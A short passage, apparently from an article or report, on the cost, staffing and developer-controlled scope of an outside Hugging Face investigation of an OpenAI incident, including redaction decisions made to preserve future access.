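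The Hugging Face investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication. If a developer had one such incident a month, investigating them would occupy three people all year and use about $4.8 million of computing. That is a small team for content moderation, but few people have the skills, and they can work only where a developer gives them access. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, chose which data to share and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a concern that developers might not invite outsiders next time.
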